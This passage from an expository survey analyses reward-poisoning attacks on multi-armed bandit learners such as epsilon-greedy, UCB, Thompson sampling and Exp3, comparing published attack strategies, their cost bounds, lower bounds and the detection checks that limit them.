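UCB is different because its bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing. Liu and Shroff don't analyse this case separately, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the learner has pulled arm 1 $n$ times and the target so often that the target's own bonus and radius are negligible. The margins on arm 1 have been about $\beta(1), \beta(2), \ldots, \beta(n)$. The radius falls roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, so the average of these margins is close to $2\beta(n)$, and this is about how far the learner's average for arm 1 lies below its average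 for the target. UCB pulls arm 1 again if the bonus is larger:

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}} \;>\; 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\left(\frac{K(\pi n)^2}{3\delta}\right)}.$$

Both sides contain the factor $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which cancels. What remains is a comparison between $\log t$ on the left and $\log n$ plus a constant on the right. If the learner had pulled arm 1 only about $\log t$ times, the right side would be far too small, so the learner would keep pulling. Solving for $n$ gives

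$$n < t^{9/16}\sqrt{\frac{3\delta}{K\pi^2}}.$$

In the running example this is about 57 pulls in 100,000 rounds and about 750 in ten million, whereas logarithmic growth would have raised the first number by only 40%. These counts could easily be several times too high or too low, because the calculation ignores the noise and simplifies the early rounds. The growth rate is less sensitive to these simplifications. If the rate is right, ACE still succeeds against UCB in the sense used here, because $T^{9/16}$ becomes a negligible fraction of $T$ as $T$ grows, but the cost grows as a power of $T$ and Theorem 4's logarithmic bound is wrong for this learner.

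This would change if the attacker subtracted an extra fixed margin $\xi$ every time. With $\xi = 0.1$, the same calculation gives about five pulls in 100,000 rounds and about ten in ten million. In the long run the radii become negligible next to $\xi$, and UCB stops pulling the arm once $n$ reaches about $9\sigma^2 \log t/\xi^2$, which is again logarithmic in $t$. Jun and colleagues include such a margin in the attack they designed for UCB.

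The attacker could also stop updating its estimates after one pull of each arm. It would compute the bound on each gap, add a small fixed margin, and subtract that amount from then on. After the first reward, each non-target arm would then have a fixed distribution below the target's, which the learner's guarantee does cover. Theorem 4 already allows $4\beta(1)$ per pull for estimation error, so its bound accounts for nearly all of the amount subtracted. In the running example, the attacker would subtract about 1.62 each time, much more than necessary. But UCB would pull arm 1 only about three times in 100,000 rounds, so the attacker would subtract about 5 in total, less than if it kept improving its estimates.

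### Other ways to secure a margin

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* describes a variant of ACE that subtracts twice the estimated upper bound on the gap. An arm that truly beats the target by $\Delta_i$ then appears to trail it by at least $\Delta_i$. This keeps the margin from vanishing, but the margin is small for arms that barely beat the target, and the cost bound grows without limit as the smallest difference from the target approaches zero. The proof also applies the ordinary regret guarantee even though the alterations still change from pull to pull.

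The same paper has a cleaner argument for the attack that replaces every non-target reward with 0. Each non-target arm then trails the target by the target's mean $\mu_K$ throughout. Nothing drifts, so the learner's guarantee applies directly. For a learner whose regret is at most of order $\sum_i \log T/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance of arm $i$ from the best arm, the number of altered rewards is at most of order

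$$\frac{(K-1)\log T}{\mu_K^2}.$$

The bound is good only when the target's mean is reasonably far above zero. For example, the worst New York headline had a click rate of about 0.56%, which makes $1/\mu_K^2$ about 32,000.

Garcelon and colleagues replace non-target rewards in a similar way but add zero-mean noise so that the altered rewards still look random. They prove that this works against any no-regret learner when the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also adapt ACE by aiming a fixed percentage below the attacker's estimate of the target's mean, which leaves a lasting margin if that mean is positive. They have no proof covering every learner for this version, although the total change to the rewards grew more slowly than $T$ in their experiments. They explain that without a known lowest reward, the attacker has to adapt to what it observes, which makes the learner's problem non-stationary.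 The same explanation applies to ACE.

### The simulation

Liu and Shroff tested ACE on the running example with $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 rounds, averaging over 100 trials. They attacked epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, UCB and Thompson sampling, and repeated the experiment with other gaps. At a gap of 1, target pulls grew linearly under attack for all three learners. The attacker used the same formula each time, so these results support the claim that ACE can hijack quite different algorithms without adjustment.

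The attack costs were small compared with the learner's loss, rose with the gap, and were clearly higher for UCB than for the other two learners. Liu and Shroff explain that epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling settle quickly on the arm that appears best, while UCB's exploration of the other arm may keep increasing. This explanation fits both the calculation above and their comparison of ACE with the attacks that Jun and colleagues tailored to particular learners. ACE's attack cost was slightly higher than that of the tailored attack on epsilon-greedy and much higher than that of the one on UCB.

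The cost curves do not confirm the logarithmic bound, although Liu and Shroff take them as confirmation. Over a single run of 100,000 rounds, any curve stays below some multiple of $\log T$, including one that grows like $T^{9/16}$. Testing the growth rate would require much longer runs against UCB, and preferably several values of $\sigma$ and $K$.

### Attacks on learners built for changing rewards

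Some learners have guarantees that don't require fixed distributions. In an *adversarial bandit* problem, the rewards can follow any sequence within known limits. Theorists usually state the problem with losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and compare the learner with the single arm that has the lowest total loss over the whole run. The standard algorithm is Exp3, which picks arms at random and gradually shifts probability away from arms that produce losses. Because Exp3 has to handle arbitrary sequences, its regret grows like $\sqrt T$, much faster than $\log T$.

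*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) describes an attack on learners of this type in which the attacker knows only how fast the learner's regret grows. The regret is assumed to be of order $T^q$, with $q$ between 1/2 and 1. In the easier of the paper's two cases, the target arm's loss is always at least $\rho$ below the maximum of 1. The attacker raises every other arm's loss to 1 and leaves the target arm's losses unchanged.

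Ma and Zhou's proof depends on the attacker fixing this rule before the first round. The learner sees only the loss of the arm it picks, so it behaves exactly as it would if the altered losses were the true ones. The regret guarantee that Ma and Zhou use covers every loss sequence that doesn't respond to the learner's choices, including the altered one. Under the altered losses, each non-target pull adds at least $\rho$ to the regret, so the learner can make at most about $T^q/\rho$ of them. The cost has the same bound because no alteration exceeds 1. This argument would not work for ACE, even against Exp3, because ACE's alterations depend on how often the learner has pulled each arm.

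The bound also shows why an attacker must corrupt rewards more when the learner's regret grows faster. Such a learner keeps returning to arms that look bad, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time. Over a million rounds, $T^{0.5}$ is 1,000 and $T^{0.9}$ is about 250,000. Quickly abandoning arms that look inferior helps a learner when there is no attacker, but it also makes the learner quickly abandon good arms that an attacker has made look inferior.

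Ma and Zhou's experiments show the effect. The target had a constant loss of 0.5 and the only other arm a loss of 0. They attacked Exp3 and a variant called ExpRb, which its designers built to withstand a total alteration of up to some assumed amount $\Phi$. The larger $\Phi$ is, the weaker the regret guarantee becomes. These are the averages over ten runs of a million rounds:

| Learner | Assumed alteration $\Phi$ | Rounds on the target | Attack cost |
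|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| ExpRb | $T^{0.5}$ = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| ExpRb | $T^{0.7}$ ≈ 16,000 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| ExpRb | $T^{0.9}$ ≈ 250,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

Without an attack, Exp3 chose the target in about 1.5% of rounds. The most cautious version of ExpRb raised the attack cost to 25 times as much but still chose the worse arm most of the time. For Exp3, the attack cost grew by a factor of between four and five with each tenfold increase in the horizon, which is somewhat faster than $\sqrt T$ but much slower than linear.

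The harder case is a target whose loss may be 1 in every round. The attacker can't raise the other arms' losses above 1, so it has to lower the target's loss in nearly every round. Ma and Zhou limit the total change to the losses by using a margin that shrinks on a schedule. In round $t$, the attacker lowers the target's loss to $1 - t^{-s}$ if it is higher. A smaller $s$ keeps the margin wider, so the learner settles on the target sooner, but each target pull requires a larger change. The non-target pulls number at most about $T^{q+s}$, while the changes to the target add up to about $T^{1-s}$. The two balance at $s = (1-q)/2$, for a total change of order $T^{(1+q)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ against Exp3. The proof still works here with a vanishing margin because the attacker fixes in advance how fast it vanishes and the learner's guarantee allows for changing losses. In a test where the target always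 had loss 1 and the other arm loss 0, Exp3 chose the target in 92.4% of a million rounds under this schedule, with a total change to the losses of 114,000.

Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. An attack that works on every learner with regret of order $T^q$ must cost at least order $T^q$ against some learner in some environment. The learner in their proof is a slow version of Exp3 that starts with equal probabilities and reacts to each loss with a strength of about $T^{-q}$. They show that this learner pulls any given arm at least about

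$$\frac{T}{K} - T^{1-q} \times (\text{total loss received from the arm})$$

times in expectation. To reduce a non-target arm to a vanishing share of the rounds, the total loss received from it must therefore reach the order of $T^q$. If the arm's true losses are all zero, the attacker has to supply the whole amount.

This lower bound matches the cost of the attack in the easier case up to a constant factor. In the harder case, a gap remains between $T^q$ and $T^{(1+q)/2}$, or between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{3/4}$ when $q = 1/2$. Ma and Zhou leave open which is closer to the lowest achievable cost. The lower bound applies only to a single method used against all learners with a given regret rate. An attacker who knows which algorithm the learner runs may be able to achieve a lower cost.

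## Attacks tailored to epsilon-greedy and UCB learners

Epsilon-greedy and UCB compare the arms' average rewards, and an attacker who knows this can control the averages directly. Jun and colleagues designed their two attacks this way, a year before ACE. After each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker calculates what the learner's average for that arm is about to become. It then subtracts just enough from the reward to put that average below the target arm's by a safety margin, or nothing if the average is already low enough. ACE instead chooses each subtraction separately, so if it lowers one reward by more than necessary, it never recovers the excess.

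### The attack on epsilon-greedy

To win the exploitation rounds, the attacker has to keep the target's average the highest at the end of every round. If the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$ in round $t$, the attacker enforces

$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t)),$$

where $\beta$ is the confidence radius. The smallest subtraction that achieves this is

$$\alpha_t = \max\big(0,\ N_i(t-1)\,\hat\mu_i(t-1) + r_t^0 - N_i(t)\,[\hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t))]\big).$$

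The first two terms add up to the total reward the learner would record for arm $i$ if the attacker left the new reward unchanged. The last term is the largest total that satisfies the condition, and the attacker subtracts the difference from the new reward.

Suppose the learner in the running example pulls the target first and then explores arm 1 three times, at long intervals. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every reward equal its mean.

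| Pull of arm 1 | Target pulls so far | Highest average allowed for arm 1 | Subtracted | Reward the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.62 | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| Second | 10 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Third | 1,000 | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The third subtraction is little more than half the true gap, so the learner receives a reward well above the target's usual reward. The learner's average for arm 1 is still −0.04 because the first reward was so low. The attacker subtracted too much at the start, when it knew little about the target, and reduced later subtractions by the excess. It subtracts 3.12 in total, while ACE would have subtracted 4.25 over the same three pulls.

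The margin is two radii because the target's average keeps changing after the attack on arm 1. That average may be as much as one radius above the target's true mean at the time of the attack and as much as one radius below it later, so it can fall by at most two radii. The radius only shrinks as the target gets more pulls, so the attacker doesn't have to revisit arm 1 until the learner pulls it again. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then chooses the target in every exploitation round. The proof assumes that the learner tries the target first, so that there is an average to compare with. The attacker has no influence on which arm the learner chooses in exploration rounds.

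The cost depends on the number of pulls and the average price per pull. Each subtraction corrects a running total, so the attacker's whole spending on arm $i$, up to the latest pull at which it had to subtract something, is

$$N_i(t)\,\big[\hat\mu_i^0(t) - \hat\mu_K(t) + 2\beta(N_K(t))\big],$$

which is less than $N_i(t)\,[\Delta_i + \beta(N_i(t)) + 3\beta(N_K(t))]$ when the attacker's estimates hold. The average price per pull approaches the gap as the radii shrink. If the learner explores with probability $\varepsilon_t = cK/t$ for some constant $c$, it pulls each non-target arm about $c\log T$ times. The gap contributes $\Delta_i$ to each of those pulls, while the estimation error contributes $N_i\,\beta(N_i)$ in total, which grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{N_i}$. For a fixed number of arms, the cost is therefore at most of order

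$$\Big(\sum_{i \ne K} \Delta_i\Big)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T},$$

ignoring factors of $\log\log T$. The full guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, since the number of exploration rounds is also random. The attacker doesn't need to know the exploration schedule. It applies the same rule under any schedule and pays more if the learner explores more.

In the simulations of Jun and colleagues, the learner explored with probability $1/t$. With a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, it chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without an attack. A learner on this schedule makes about five exploratory or initial pulls of each arm in 10,000 rounds, so almost all the rounds the attacker lost were unavoidable. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds each, the attack cost grew in proportion to $\log t$, and faster for larger gaps. With more noise, the cost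 at first grew more like $\sqrt{\log t}$ and took longer to settle into logarithmic growth, as the two terms of the bound predict.

### A fixed margin for UCB

The same attack would fail against UCB, whose bonus makes the learner return to neglected arms. As the target's pulls accumulate, the margin $2\beta(N_K)$ shrinks at about the same rate as the bonuses. If we set the margin equal to the difference between the two bonuses, UCB in the running example keeps pulling arm 1 in roughly one round out of seven. Each of these pulls would add about 1 to the attack cost, so the total would be linear in $T$.

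Jun and colleagues therefore add a constant $\Delta_0 > 0$ of the attacker's choosing. (Despite the notation, this is a margin and not the gap of any arm.) The attacker lets the first reward of every arm through unchanged. From then on, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker makes the smallest subtraction that ensures

$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_K(t-1) - 2\beta(N_K(t-1)) - \Delta_0.$$

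The formula for $\alpha_t$ is the same as before except for the extra $\Delta_0$ inside the square brackets.

After such a pull, the two radii absorb any later fall in the target's average, so arm $i$ stays at least $\Delta_0$ behind. As under the oracle attack, UCB can return to it only while $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$ exceeds the margin. Allowing for the first pulls, this gives

$$N_i(T) \le 2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T.$$

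Zeng and colleagues instead bound how long the learner goes without pulling an arm. In the notation used here, their Lemma 4.1 shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner does not pull an arm with $n$ pulls and this margin again before round $e^{n\Delta_0^2/9\sigma^2}$. Each additional pull multiplies that round number by $e^{\Delta_0^2/9\sigma^2}$. In the running example, this factor is 1.12 for a margin of 0.1, 16 for a margin of 0.5, and about 67,000 for a margin of 1.

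If $n$ is the limit on the number of pulls, the total cost is at most $n\sum_{i \ne K}(\Delta_i + \Delta_0)$ plus an estimation-error term that grows roughly like $\sigma K\sqrt{n}$. The exact bounds for the running example are given below.

| Margin $\Delta_0$ | Most pulls of arm 1, $T = 100{,}000$ | Cost at most | Most pulls of arm 1, $T = 10$ million | Cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 138 | 147 | 188 |
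| 0.2 | 27 | 44 | 38 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 14 |

As with the oracle's margin, raising $\Delta_0$ lowers the attack cost only up to a point. The turning point is near $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, where the second term in the limit on pulls falls to 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100,000 rounds, the turning point is at a $\Delta_0$ of about 1.

An attacker who knows $T$ can choose a margin of this size in advance. Jun and colleagues show that the part of the attack cost that grows with $T$ is then only of order $\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$. The attacker still has to offset the gaps $\Delta_i$, but only for a bounded number of pulls. If the attacker doesn't know $T$, Jun and colleagues suggest a margin proportional to $\sigma$, which gives a cost of order $(\sum_{i \ne K}\Delta_i + \sigma K)\log T$. Any fixed margin becomes too small if the run is long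 enough.

In practice, "eventually" can mean a very long time, because $\sqrt{\log T}$ grows slowly. In the running example, a margin of 1 limits the learner to three pulls of arm 1 for more than four billion rounds. An attacker who doesn't know the horizon could guess a large value and lose very little.

Jun and colleagues conclude that an attack designed for one algorithm can beat the oracle attack when the horizon $T$ is known, even though the oracle knows all the means. This holds for an oracle with a fixed margin, but an oracle that uses the best margin for UCB and $T$ also reaches a cost of order $K\sqrt{\log T}$. The lower cost therefore comes from knowing the learner and the horizon.

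### One large payment, then a long wait

The bounds above don't show how unevenly the attacker's changes to the rewards are distributed across rounds. In the running example with $\Delta_0 = 0.1$, suppose again that the rewards equal their means. The learner pulls arm 1 in round 1 and receives 1, pulls the target in round 2 and receives 0, and naturally returns to arm 1 in round 3. The attacker has seen only one reward from the target, so the margin is $2\beta(1) + 0.1$, or about 0.72. To bring the average of arm 1's two rewards down to −0.72, the attacker has to subtract 3.45 from the second one, because it must also offset the unaltered first reward.

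After that, the learner does not pull arm 1 again until the bonus for an arm with two pulls exceeds 0.72, around round 117,000. The timing depends heavily on chance, because the attacker has based arm 1's average on a single reward from the target. The learner returns around round 6,000 if that reward was 0.1 too high, and around round 3.7 million if it was 0.1 too low.

When the learner returns, the attacker knows the target's mean almost exactly, and the radii add little to the margin. A margin of about 0.1 must then offset a bonus of about 0.7. The learner pulls arm 1 roughly a hundred times in quick succession, and each pull adds about 1.1 to the attack cost. So with a margin this small, the early corruption only postpones most of the cost. Zuo ran this attack on the same problem for a million rounds and measured an average cost of 129.4, close to this calculation's result for a margin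 of 0.1. With a margin of 1, the cost in round 3 would be 5.25, and the learner would not return for more than $10^{25}$ rounds.

Jun and colleagues saw the same pattern in 100 runs of ten million rounds each. The attack cost jumped near the beginning and then grew slowly, and the total was lower for larger margins. In the run described earlier, UCB pulled arm 1 only twice in ten million rounds. The attacker never alters an arm's first reward, so it took control by changing a single reward. Without an attack, the target got 156 pulls, about what UCB gives an arm that trails by 0.1. Under attack, UCB pulls arm 1 far less often than that because the attacker makes it look much worse than an ordinary inferior arm.

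Such a large change is also easy to detect. In the example, the consistency test by Wang and colleagues would detect the attack in round 3, because the learner's first interval for arm 1 (0.69 to 1.31) doesn't overlap with its second (−0.97 to −0.47). In their simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected this attack on UCB with high probability.

When rewards are bounded, the attacker may also be unable to change them as much as the attack requires. In the example, the learner receives a reward of −2.45, which falls outside a range such as 0 to 1. *Beyond Reward Suppression* tests an attack that lowers non-target rewards but keeps them within the valid range. The experiment used film ratings converted to 0 or 1, with ten films as arms. The target was *Glitter*, which viewers liked only 1.6% of the time. Over a million rounds, UCB still chose the other films nearly half the time. The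 attack can't lower a film's average reward below 0, so *Glitter*'s lead can't exceed 0.016. At the noise level in that experiment, UCB has to choose each of the nine other films roughly 50,000 times before such a small difference keeps it from choosing them.

### The value of knowing the algorithm

In the simulation by Liu and Shroff described earlier, ACE had a slightly higher attack cost than the tailored attack on epsilon-greedy and a much higher attack cost than the tailored attack on UCB, which they ran with $\Delta_0 = \sigma = 0.1$.

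Against epsilon-greedy, neither attacker can change the number of exploratory pulls, so they differ only in how much they alter the reward on each pull. The tailored attacker offsets early changes that were larger than necessary by making later ones smaller, so its changes total a little over 6 across the six or so pulls of arm 1, compared with about 8 for ACE.

Against UCB, the number of pulls depends on the attack. ACE, with its shrinking margin, has to alter dozens of rewards in every run. The tailored attacker knows how the bonus grows, so it can calculate how far to lower an arm to keep the learner away for a given time. By the calculation above, it would need to alter only one reward in about half of the runs, even with the small margin in this comparison. That margin also forgoes most of the possible reduction in the total change to rewards. With $\Delta_0 = 1$, the total would be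 about 5 in almost every run.

Much of this advantage comes from having a fixed margin at all. As the previous section showed, ACE with an extra margin of 0.1 would hold UCB to about five pulls in 100,000 rounds. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm could add a margin of 1, which would be unnecessary only if the learner turned out to be epsilon-greedy. In that case the attacker would change rewards by a total of about 14 over the six pulls, instead of 8.

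A wrong guess about the algorithm can lead to much more perturbation. The UCB attack works on epsilon-greedy but perturbs the rewards more than necessary, while the total perturbation from using the epsilon-greedy attack on UCB grows linearly with the number of rounds. Both attacks also rely on the learner weighting all past rewards equally. In the first table, the third reward from arm 1 reached the learner as 0.43, and only the older, lower rewards kept the arm's average below the target's. A learner that gave more weight to recent rewards, or discarded old ones, would conclude that arm 1 had become the better arm. ACE is less vulnerable because it lowers every reward by at least the full gap, so even the most recent rewards from arm 1 are lower on average than the target's.

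## The least an attack can cost

Against UCB, a fixed margin works well only for some horizons. Jun and colleagues reduced the cost to order $\sqrt{\log T}$ by choosing the margin for a known horizon $T$, but left open whether an attacker who doesn't know $T$ could do as well. They also didn't prove a lower bound, so an attack with a much lower cost might have been possible. Zuo settled both questions, up to constants and very slowly growing factors.

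### A margin that grows with every pull

In Zuo's attack on UCB, the margin depends on how often the learner has pulled the arm. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker makes the smallest subtraction that ensures

$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_K(t) - 2\beta(N_K(t)) - 3\sigma e^{N_i(t)},$$

where $N_i(t)$ includes the current pull. The last term is about $8.2\sigma$ on the first pull, and every further pull multiplies it by $e \approx 2.7$. The attacker alters even the first reward from each non-target arm, so the attack assumes that the learner tries the target first.

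After $n$ pulls, the arm trails the target by at least $3\sigma e^n$, while its bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/n}$. UCB can therefore return only when

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}} > e^n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log t > n e^{2n}.$$

This requires $n < \tfrac12 \log\log t$. Zuo's Lemma 2 therefore shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner has pulled each non-target arm at most $\lceil \tfrac12\log\log t \rceil$ times by any round $t$. This limit grows so slowly that it is 2 for every horizon between about 1,600 and $5 \times 10^{23}$ rounds.

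The cost follows from the number of pulls. As in the earlier tailored attacks, each subtraction corrects a running total, so after $n$ pulls the attacker has subtracted about $n(\Delta_i + 3\sigma e^n)$ from arm $i$, plus an allowance for estimation error. Since $n$ is at most $\tfrac12\log\log T + 1$, the factor $e^n$ is at most $e\sqrt{\log T}$. Summed over the arms, the cost is at most of order

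$$K\sigma\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_{i \neq K}\Delta_i,$$

ignoring factors of $\log\log T$. The attacker never uses $T$, and the bound holds at every horizon simultaneously. With a fixed margin and an unknown horizon, the gaps were multiplied by $\log T$. Here they are multiplied by $\log\log T$ at most.

In the running example, suppose the learner pulls the target and then arm 1, and both rewards equal their means. The attacker has to lower arm 1's average to $-(0.62 + 0.82) = -1.44$, so it subtracts 2.44 from the reward. UCB then doesn't pull arm 1 again until about round ten billion. On that second pull the attacker would subtract about 4 more, and the learner would then avoid arm 1 for more than $10^{47}$ rounds.

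The attack also tolerates errors in the attacker's estimate of the learner's bonus. If the true bonus is $c$ times as large as the attacker thinks, the learner can return while $e^n < c\sqrt{\log t}$, which adds only about $\log c$ pulls. With a fixed margin, the same error would multiply the number of pulls by about $c^2$.

### The attack on Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling has no bonus for the attacker to outgrow, but over a long run it makes many random draws, and some of them will be extreme. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every draw stays within

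$$\zeta(t) = \sqrt{2\log\frac{\pi^2 K t^2}{3\delta}}$$

of the arm's average. If a non-target arm trails the target by more than $2\zeta(t)$, its draw can't exceed the target's even when both are as extreme as this bound allows. The quantity $2\zeta(t)$ is at most $4\sqrt{\log t}$ plus a constant, so the attacker uses the margin

$$4e^{N_i(t)} + \sqrt{8\log\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}}$$

on top of the usual $2\beta(N_K(t))$. The exponential term again limits each non-target arm to about $\tfrac12\log\log T$ pulls. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the cost is at most of order

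$$K\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_{i\neq K}\Delta_i + K(\sigma+1)\sqrt{\log\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}}.$$

The part that grows with $T$ contains $\sigma$ for UCB but not for Thompson sampling. UCB scales its bonus to the noise in the rewards, so the attacker has to lower an arm's rewards further when they are noisier. Zuo's version of Thompson sampling draws samples with variance $1/N_i$ regardless of the noise, so $\sigma$ matters only through the attacker's estimation error.

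### The measured costs

Zuo simulated both attacks for a million rounds with two arms, and ran the UCB attack by Jun and colleagues for comparison. These are the average costs with a gap of 1:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Earlier attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

UCB costs less to attack than the other learner when the noise is low and more when it is high, as the bounds predict. The gap affects the cost of Zuo's attack much less than that of the earlier attack. At $\sigma = 0.1$, raising the gap from 0.1 to 2 increases the earlier attack's cost from 23.6 to 247.3, but Zuo's only from 1.3 to 3.6.

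No trial had more than two pulls of the non-target arm. The formula gives $\tfrac12\log\log 10^6 \approx 1.31$, which rounds up to 2, so the observation agrees with the theory. This is a weak test of the growth rate, however, because the formula gives 2 for any horizon that a simulation could reach. The costs are more informative. With $\delta = 0.05$, a single subtraction like the one worked out above comes to 2.4, 15.4 and 29.8 at the three noise levels. The measured costs are so close to these that the attacker probably altered one reward in nearly every run. (The same calculation gives 18.7 for Thompson sampling at $\sigma = 0.1$, well above the measured 13.9. Zuo's proof of the cost bound contains slightly smaller margins than the algorithm, and with those the calculation gives 13.9.)

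The comparison somewhat overstates the new attack's advantage, because the figures for the earlier attack are consistent with a margin of $\Delta_0 = \sigma$, which is far from the best choice for a million rounds. With $\Delta_0 = 10\sigma$, the earlier attack would cost about 5 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 35 at $\sigma = 1$. Most of the saving therefore comes from using a larger margin, which an attacker who knows the horizon could already do. The remaining factor of about two arises because the attack by Jun and colleagues leaves the first reward unaltered and has to offset it later. Zuo's main improvement is that the attacker no longer needs to choose a margin for a particular horizon.

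### Lower bounds for UCB and Thompson sampling

To show that no attack on UCB can do much better, Zuo considers a successful attack on a learner with two arms and normally distributed rewards. Let $t$ be the last round in which the learner pulls the target, and let $n$ be the number of times it has pulled arm 1 by then. The learner has pulled the target in most rounds, so the target's bonus is tiny. For the learner to pull the target in round $t$, arm 1's altered average must therefore be lower than the target's by roughly arm 1's whole bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/n}$.

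Arm 1's unaltered average is above the target's mean by about $\Delta_1$, give or take the estimation error. If the attacker has spent $C$ in total on arm 1, it has moved that average by at most $C/n$. Ignoring the estimation error, this gives

$$C \ge n\Delta_1 + 3\sigma\sqrt{n\log t}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $n=1$. Every further pull adds another gap for the attacker to offset, and the bonus shrinks too slowly to make up for it. Raising the target's rewards instead would do little to help, because the learner averages any change over nearly $t$ pulls.

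Random errors in the averages may favor the attacker, and allowing for them reduces the constant considerably. Since $t > T/2$, and therefore $\log t > \log T - 1$, Zuo's Theorem 3 says that an attacker who spends less than

$$\Delta_1 + 0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T - 1}$$

fails with probability at least 0.9 once $T$ is large enough: the learner pulls arm 1 in more than one round out of 26. One line of the proof has a coefficient of 2.8 where the arithmetic gives 2.4. The mistake matters only if the learner pulls arm 1 more than about $T^{0.7}$ times, and in that case offsetting the gap alone would cost far more than the stated bound, so the theorem survives for large $T$.

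For a million rounds of the running example, the theorem guarantees only that the attack cost is at least about 1.08. The simpler calculation without estimation error gives $1 + 0.3\sqrt{\log 10^6} \approx 2.1$, which is the least an attacker who knew the means and the horizon would need in a typical run. Zuo's attacker knows neither, and its cost is 2.4, so a better attack could lower the cost only slightly in this example.

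Thompson sampling needs a different argument because the learner may pull the target in a given round by chance. Zuo tracks the probability that the learner pulls arm 1. Suppose the attacker changes rewards by no more than $\Delta_1 + 0.1\sqrt{\log T}$ in total. Even if it makes the whole change on a single pull, arm 1 still gets the larger draw with probability above $T^{-0.1}$ in each round. Between rounds $T/5$ and $T/2$, the learner therefore pulls arm 1 at least $T^{0.8}$ times with high probability. Over that many pulls, the attacker's total change hardly moves the average, so in the second half of the run the learner picks arm 1 with probability above 0.4 in each round. By Theorem 4, it pulls arm 1 more than $T/10$ times with probability about 0.8.

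The constants are much looser here. With a gap of 1 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 1.4, while Zuo's attack has a cost of 13.9. An attacker who knew the horizon could subtract about 6.2 from arm 1's first reward. This would put the arm below the target by 5.2 standard deviations of that reward and leave about a 10% chance that the learner ever pulled the arm again.

Both lower bounds apply even to an attacker who knows the horizon $T$, whereas Zuo's attacks work without knowing it. Zuo suggests that this difference may explain the remaining factor of $\log\log T$.

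### Why epsilon-greedy costs more

Zuo's attacks lower the attack cost by making an arm look so bad that the learner avoids it. This doesn't work on epsilon-greedy, which explores at random regardless of how bad an arm looks. With $K=2$ and an exploration probability of $2c/t$, the learner explores each arm with probability $c/t$. With high probability, it therefore pulls arm 1 at least $\tfrac12 c\log T$ times by round $T$, whatever the attacker does.

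Each of these pulls brings in a genuine reward that is $\Delta_1$ too high on average from the attacker's point of view. In the last round in which the learner exploits and picks the target, arm 1's altered average must be below the target's, so the attacker must have offset the gap on all the earlier pulls, except for a part that estimation error might cover. Zuo allows that part to be up to two-thirds of the gap. The remaining third, over $\tfrac12 c \log T$ pulls, gives Theorem 5: an attacker who spends no more than

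$$\tfrac16\, c\,\Delta_1\log T$$

fails with probability at least 0.8 for large $T$, and the learner pulls arm 1 in more than a quarter of the rounds. The attack that Jun and colleagues designed for epsilon-greedy therefore has the best possible order.

The difference is clearer at long horizons. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ in the running example, epsilon-greedy pulls arm 1 about six times in 100,000 rounds and about twelve times in ten billion, so the cost of the attack roughly doubles from 6 to 12. UCB usually pulls arm 1 once over either horizon, at a cost of 2.4. UCB explores more efficiently than epsilon-greedy without an attack, but its exploration depends on the rewards, so the attacker can suppress it.

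If an attacker mistakenly used the growing margin against epsilon-greedy, just six pulls of an arm would raise the margin to $3\sigma e^6 \approx 121$ and the total cost to about 730. Since the learner makes about $c\log T$ exploratory pulls of the arm, the margin grows at least as fast as $T^c$. For $c \ge 1$ the cost is no longer sublinear, so the attack fails by the usual definition even though the learner keeps choosing the target.

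### When rewards have a floor

All the savings against UCB and Thompson sampling depend on very large single changes. In the running example, the learner receives a reward of $-1.44$ from an arm whose genuine rewards almost always lie between 0.7 and 1.3. The consistency test by Wang and colleagues would have nothing to compare until the second pull, but even a crude check for implausible values would catch this reward. Zeng and colleagues make the same objection about clicks and star ratings, where a system could discard any value outside the valid range. For clicks with the safe value $\sigma = 1/2$, Zuo's attacker would have to put an arm's average about 7 below the target's, but a click can't be worth less than 0.

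*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* gives the corresponding bounds for rewards that must stay between 0 and 1. If the learner has the usual logarithmic regret, the upper bound is again of order $(K-1)\log T/\mu_K^2$, for the attack that replaces every non-target reward with 0. For slower learners, whose regret is of order $\sum_i (\log T)^a/d_i^b$, with $a, b \ge 1$ and $d_i$ the distance of arm $i$ from the best arm, the cost is at most of order $(K-1)(\log T)^a/\mu_K^{b+1}$.

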